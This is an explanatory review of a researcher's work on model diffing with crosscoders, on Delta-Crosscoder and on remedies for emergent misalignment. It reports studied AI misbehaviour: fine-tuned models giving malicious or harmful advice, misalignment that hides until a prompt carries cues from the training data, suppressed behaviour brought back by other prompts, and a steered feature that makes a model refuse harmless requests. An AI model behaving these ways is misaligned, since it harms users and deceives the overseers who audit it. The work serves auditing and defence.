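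After training on 800 million data points, the DFC had recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. The DFC also beat Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy, which sets aside some features to absorb what the models have in common. That comparison is a little unfair, because the remedy gives those features the same direction in both models, whereas the random transformation had made the directions different.

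The DFC usually produced more false positives, either shared concepts that it assigned to one model or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one, and later tests can remove the false positives. Their argument is reasonable if someone has the resources to run those tests.

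### From artificial data to real models

They then compared two pairs of real models. The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each pair, they collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from conversations with chatbots.

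The two models in a pair divide text into tokens, the units a model processes, in different ways. One may read "1989" as a single token, while the other reads "198" and then "9". The program extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then compares the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with a target of 200 active at a time. Training each crosscoder took about a day on one graphics processor.

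Dividing the dictionary did not worsen the reconstruction. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations of Llama and Qwen, and their features were equally easy to interpret. Both designs would miss any difference between the models that lies in the remaining 18%.

Before looking for differences, they checked that the shared features linked the two models. They took directions that make Llama "evil", sycophantic (excessively flattering) or prone to inventing facts, and found the ten shared features closest to each. They then combined the matching Qwen directions and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen's behaviour changed in much the same way as Llama's had. However, they showed only sample answers and did not measure how often the transfer worked.

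To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate the feature's direction, then steered both models by adding or subtracting the direction as each model ran, to see how its output changed. Claude Opus 4.1 compared the answers to three open-ended prompts, such as "Tell me something", and rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a feature whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5.

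They drew 500 features at random from each of the DFC's reserved sets. From the standard crosscoder they took the 500 with the most extreme relative norms for each model, which favored the standard crosscoder. Even so, a score of 5 was more common among the DFC's features, and a score of 1 was far more common among the standard crosscoder's. The standard crosscoder's 500 most Llama-specific features had an average R of 0.89, the same as in the example above, so even these contributed to the reconstruction of Qwen.

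A score of 5 is weaker evidence than it sounds. One Llama feature with the top score concerned floating islands. Steering made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". This may mean only that the translation failed. Other features with perfect scores concerned hiking trails, winter storms and leap years, which both models can surely discuss. (As printed, the formula for translating a direction also adds the map's constant term. That term belongs in the translation of a whole activation vector but not of a direction, and it would push every translated feature the same way.)

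Jiralerspong and Bricken define an exclusive feature as a representation with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, and they caution that the other model may still represent the concept.

### Three features and their steering tests

The strongest finding is a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The feature responds to text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, Qwen declined to answer. With the feature subtracted, Qwen described the protests, the use of the army and reports of civilian deaths. With the feature added, it defended the government's actions as "aimed at maintaining social stability and national unity".

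They repeated the test on 30 questions about China, varying the steering strength, and had Claude rate the answers. Qwen agreed with CCP positions more when they added the feature and less when they subtracted it, and its answers stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect on Llama. With the feature added, Qwen also brought up the CCP in answers about other countries, so the feature does not seem to represent propaganda in general.

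Three narrower Qwen features concerned Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending to developing countries. Adding the Taiwan feature at high strength made Qwen answer "What's on your mind?" with a claim to be "the only legitimate government of China".

In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other nations or has a special mission. Adding it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, and a similar test on 30 questions confirmed the effect in Llama but not in Qwen. Subtracting it had no interpretable effect. This result is weaker than the one for the CCP feature. Qwen censors its answers without any steering, and removing the CCP feature stops the censorship, so that feature helps explain Qwen's ordinary behaviour. Llama's ordinary answers were already balanced, and the test shows that the American exceptionalism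 feature can produce nationalist claims, but not that it influences Llama's normal behaviour.

The comparison between GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model produced a feature for copyright refusal. GPT-OSS often refuses to reproduce copyrighted text, while the DeepSeek model readily tries. With the feature subtracted, GPT-OSS attempted the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", but in most such cases it invented the text and soon became incoherent. With the feature added, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Earlier research on censorship in Chinese models had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but they had not known about the copyright difference. It is therefore their best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for, although anyone who thought to test both models for it could have found it easily.

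The same comparison produced a GPT-OSS feature that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT, and another CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. They present the CCP feature as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but the replication is not very independent because DeepSeek built that model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model.

### How much the method leaves to the auditor

These features are a tiny fraction of what the DFC produced. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the two reserved sets held 13,106 features. About 9,260 were active and had a description that Claude could use to recognise the text that activated them. Claude flagged 602 of those as possibly harmful or otherwise important. Only five had both a clear political meaning and a clear effect when steered.

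Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sex, hacking and similar subjects, and the two sets often contained near-duplicates. Both sets had a feature for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, for instance, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models do the same thing through different internal mechanisms, and they acknowledge that many of these features may be false positives. They recommend using the DFC as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. Describing and scoring the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment.

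The results also depend on how much of the dictionary is reserved and on the random starting point of training. They trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, three of them with the same 5% division but different random seeds:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder (1 run) | DFC, 1% reserved (1 run) | DFC, 3% reserved (1 run) | DFC, 5% reserved (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
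| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 |

The CCP feature therefore appeared in all five DFCs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Some of the matches are loose. The feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken counted as American exceptionalism in the 3% run responds to persuasive political language more generally, and one of the CCP features also covers Cuba, Ethiopia and North Korea. They conclude that the method finds prominent differences reliably but finer ones only sometimes, and they call for work to make it more stable.

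The variation also weakens their comparison with the standard crosscoder, which they trained only once. The crosscoder missed the American exceptionalism feature, but so did one of the DFCs. It found a CCP feature, although 1,897 other features ranked as more specific to Qwen. An auditor working down that ranking would still have reached it after checking as many features as the 5% DFC reserves for Qwen.

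The method also does not show where a feature came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), their Anthropic article for general readers, says that developers may have trained the behaviours deliberately or that the behaviours may have emerged from the data by accident.

The DFC had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which was what researchers had mostly used crosscoders for until then. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature that appear as exclusive to each model. They left the problem for future work, and Jiralerspong returned to it in a later paper on Delta-Crosscoder. The problem matters for the use they had in mind, because they suggested that model diffing might have caught the sycophancy introduced by OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Comparing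 GPT-4o before and after an update is probably closer to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version than to comparing Llama with Qwen.

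## Later papers, public statements and present position, 2026

In a March 2026 article for Anthropic, Jiralerspong and Bricken make the case for model diffing to general readers. Tests written by people cover only the risks they anticipate, and the article compares looking for other risks to searching a million lines of code for security flaws. Jiralerspong and Bricken want model comparisons to show auditors where models differ, much as a diff tool shows a programmer the 50 lines that changed.

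Their argument works best when the auditor already trusts one of the models. They compare the auditor to an encyclopedia editor who can skip unchanged entries because the previous edition was sound. When the two models come from rival companies, neither is a vetted earlier edition, and a fault common to both would be among the shared features, which this kind of audit doesn't cover. The comparison with code also overstates the crosscoder's accuracy. A diff tool lists every changed line and nothing else, while a crosscoder misses some differences and flags many that don't matter.

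Jiralerspong and Bricken concede that the method is "not a silver bullet" and, as in their paper, present it as a screening step. Their main example is less convincing, because they describe the CCP alignment feature as an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests miss, although they had expected to find political differences. When they wrote the article, they had not yet applied the method to frontier models, the most capable ones available.

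### Delta-Crosscoder

In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues designed a crosscoder for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the kind of comparison that had been difficult for the DFC. Aly Kassem of Mila is the first of the four authors and Jiralerspong the second. The paper appeared at an ICLR workshop on trustworthy AI.

The difficulty is greatest after narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on data about a single subject or task. Such training may change a model's behaviour a good deal while changing its activations only slightly, and only on some inputs, so the crosscoder's bias towards shared features does more harm.

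An invented example shows how little a small change counts. Suppose that the activation vectors of the base model and the fine-tuned model, a and b, each have length 100 and differ by a vector of length 10. Before the crosscoder has explained anything, its total squared error is 20,000, which splits exactly into two parts:

‖a‖² + ‖b‖² = ½‖a + b‖² + ½‖b − a‖² = 19,950 + 50

Only 50 of the 20,000 comes from the difference between the models, so training gains very little by describing it.

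Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the training objective that depends only on the difference:

‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ,ft − dᵢ,base)‖²

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ,ft and dᵢ,base are its directions in the fine-tuned and base models. The sum leaves out the features that the researchers have set aside as shared, so those features cannot reduce this error. (Kassem and colleagues multiply the term by 0.005 and report that larger weights dominated training. If the term and the ordinary error were on the same scale, so small a weight would hardly matter, so their code presumably scales the two differently.)

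They also changed the dictionary and the training text. Only 20% of the dictionary is shared, compared with 90% in the main DFC experiments. The other features keep a direction in both models, so their relative decoder norm is informative again. The researchers use it to choose three features to test. For about a tenth of the training text, one of the two models answers an ordinary prompt and both models then process the answer. The fine-tuned model's answers tend to show what fine-tuning changed, which gives the crosscoder more examples of it.

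By default, the training text also includes the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without that data in two of their settings and found mostly the same features.

They tested the method on ten models, each with a known peculiarity produced by other researchers' techniques. Six show emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

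| What fine-tuning taught | Test models | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact about baking or about a Kansas vote on abortion | 2 | The base model endorsed the false claim |
| Hiding the word "gold" while giving hints | 1 | The model became more cautious or spoke in riddles, but did not reveal the word |
| A preference for cats, learned from lists of numbers | 1 | Weak and inconsistent, but clearer when the question was about favourite animals |
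| Bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice | 6 | The base model gave harmful answers; subtracting the feature made the fine-tuned model less harmful |

A method succeeded on a test model if steering and the texts that most activated a feature both supported a link to the fine-tuning. This standard is lenient, as the cat model shows. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier design with designated shared features on six, and standard crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of them). Kassem and colleagues write that the DFC does not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning, but they did not include it in this comparison.

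They describe the other methods' failures as false positives, but a method that finds nothing has produced a false negative. An auditor would want to know how many of the flagged features are false positives. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three features had a systematic effect, so the other two were false positives. Checking three features is still far less work than checking the thousands in a DFC's reserved sets.

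As a further check, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. This was an easy case because b − a is always zero for identical models, and a pair with only harmless differences would be harder.

### The case for simpler methods

A much simpler method does about as well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, then average the differences at each position. They translate these averages into words with existing tools, and also add the averages to the model's activations to see what it writes. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the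 web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning.

They call this the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They gave its results for 33 test models to an AI agent that could also question the models. Compared with agents that could only question the models, this agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

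Kassem and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from two steered answers and five texts that activated a Delta-Crosscoder feature. They compared Delta-Crosscoder's scores with the best published ADL scores. The two methods were roughly level on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both had perfect scores on the hidden word. ADL did better on the cat preference.

Subtraction works well, but a dictionary of some 20,000 features may still be worth training. Kassem and colleagues argue that their method makes the analysis quicker because it does not need an agent to question the model. But the crosscoder first has to train on about 200 million tokens, far more text than ADL uses. A better reason is that a dictionary can separate changes that an average would mix together. In the models with emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder found one feature that produced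 harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal feature made the models reject even harmless requests, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Subtraction makes no sense there, because the numbers in the two activation vectors have unrelated meanings. This is a good argument for the DFC, but not for Delta-Crosscoder, which also relies on subtraction.

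Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces they found are a form of overfitting to repetitive training data, because mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. This doubt affects both methods, since narrowly fine-tuned test models may be much easier to interpret than a commercial update trained on varied data. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes do not show that it would have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which Jiralerspong and Bricken use as their example of a bad update.

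### Mixing in harmless data

Jiralerspong also worked on preventing emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the phenomenon when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, as Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a survey failed to predict this result. They also found that a model can learn to behave badly in only one domain, but that general misalignment is more stable and more efficient.

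One proposed remedy is interleaving, or mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data, but the evidence on it conflicts. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) used carefully selected harmless examples to reduce emergent misalignment by about 94% on average, and the model still learned the narrow task. The selected examples worked well even when they added only 5% to the data.

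However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that interleaving can leave a model that seems safe until a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. In *ContextLift* (2026), generic safe data lowered the rate of misaligned answers to between 1.9% and 5.6%. A single sentence hinting at the subject of the harmful data then raised the rate to 18.9% for security advice, 41.9% for legal advice and 58.2% for medical advice.

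In *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Jiralerspong and co-authors investigated why mixing harmless data into training worked in some studies and failed in others. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the standard test of emergent misalignment, which uses short questions. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment, so the length of the test questions may make a remedy look better or worse than it is.

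*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports this criticism of the tests. Most evaluations use no more than about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten, so the results depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose. The results also depend on which model judges the answers and on the score at which an answer counts as misaligned.

Jiralerspong and co-authors also found a region in the model's activations that predicts whether a set of harmless examples will prevent emergent misalignment. When they rewrote harmless examples so that their activations fell in this region, misalignment decreased substantially in both models. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but rewriting also changes the wording, so something other than the position of the activations could have reduced misalignment.

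*ContextLift* changes the harmless data in another way, by putting a sentence describing a situation before each request. The presence of such a sentence mattered more than its content. Using the same safety data twice did not help.

### Why suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculation prompting, a different remedy, adds an instruction to behave harmfully, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every harmful example during fine-tuning. This is meant to make the model connect the harmful behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. But Tan and colleagues had found that some other prompts could bring the behaviour back, including "You write secure code", which has almost nothing in common with the original instruction.

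In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Rose Nayoung Kwon, Samy Mammeri and colleagues investigated which prompts do this. Kwon and Mammeri share first authorship, and Jiralerspong is the last of the five authors. The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on bad medical, financial, legal, security and extreme-sports advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. They then replaced that instruction with various others and asked the models questions outside the training subjects, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers.

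The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no instruction, and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction. Less direct prompts, about risky advice or unusual tips, also increased the rate. These results are more informative because an instruction to be evil might have some effect on any model.

To predict the effect of an instruction t, they recorded the model's activations just before it began its answer and compared them with the average activations for the inoculated training examples, μ:

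similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation vector after the model has read the instruction t and the question q. They used different questions to measure the model's behaviour, so the two measurements could not match merely because they shared questions. For comparison, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar in meaning each instruction was to the original.

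They ran a second experiment with models that had learned to answer in another language and in capital letters, where the inoculating instruction was "You always capitalize your responses." The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how often the behaviour returned. A value of 1 means the measure ranked the instructions perfectly, 0 means it was no help, and a negative value means it tended to rank them backwards.

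| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values probably arise because some instructions told the model not to use capitals, which resembles the original instruction in wording but has the opposite effect. The comparison slightly favours activations, because the researchers chose the network layer with the highest correlation and the text measure had no such setting. However, they appear to have chosen the layer on held-out instructions, and the gaps in the table are large.

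Kwon and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational. An instruction might bring back the behaviour for some other reason and also happen to produce similar activations. One way to test this would be to steer the activations towards the training average, without changing the instruction, and see whether the misalignment returned. The experiments also cover only two behaviours and one family of models.

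*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) provides related evidence from six models, including Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models. The distance between a test prompt's activations and those of the harmful training prompts predicted how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning. Since those activations came from the base model, a developer could in principle estimate the risk before fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues' measure could help later by showing which of many prompts to test first. Both measures require knowing what the harmful training data looked like, so they would be of little use to an auditor without access to it.

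### Present position and public statements

The paper on inoculation prompting appeared at an ICML workshop in Seoul in 2026 and gives Jiralerspong's affiliations as the Université de Montréal and Mila. Mila still had a directory page for Jiralerspong in November 2026. The page's list of publications includes co-authored work on whether language models notice that someone is monitoring them.

In a 2025 CV, Jiralerspong lists three roles at Mila dating from 2023: chair of the lab representatives, chair of the social committee and executive member of the recruitment committee. Jiralerspong was a teaching assistant for a representation learning course at the Université de Montréal that year, and became a senior adviser to McGill's student AI society after two years as its technical project manager.

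Jiralerspong does not appear to have given an interview or talk, or written a personal post, about AI risk or governance. The three invited talks on the CV date from 2022, before the work at Anthropic. The nearest equivalent is the March 2026 article, in which Jiralerspong and Bricken discuss how to audit models but take no position on regulation or the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.
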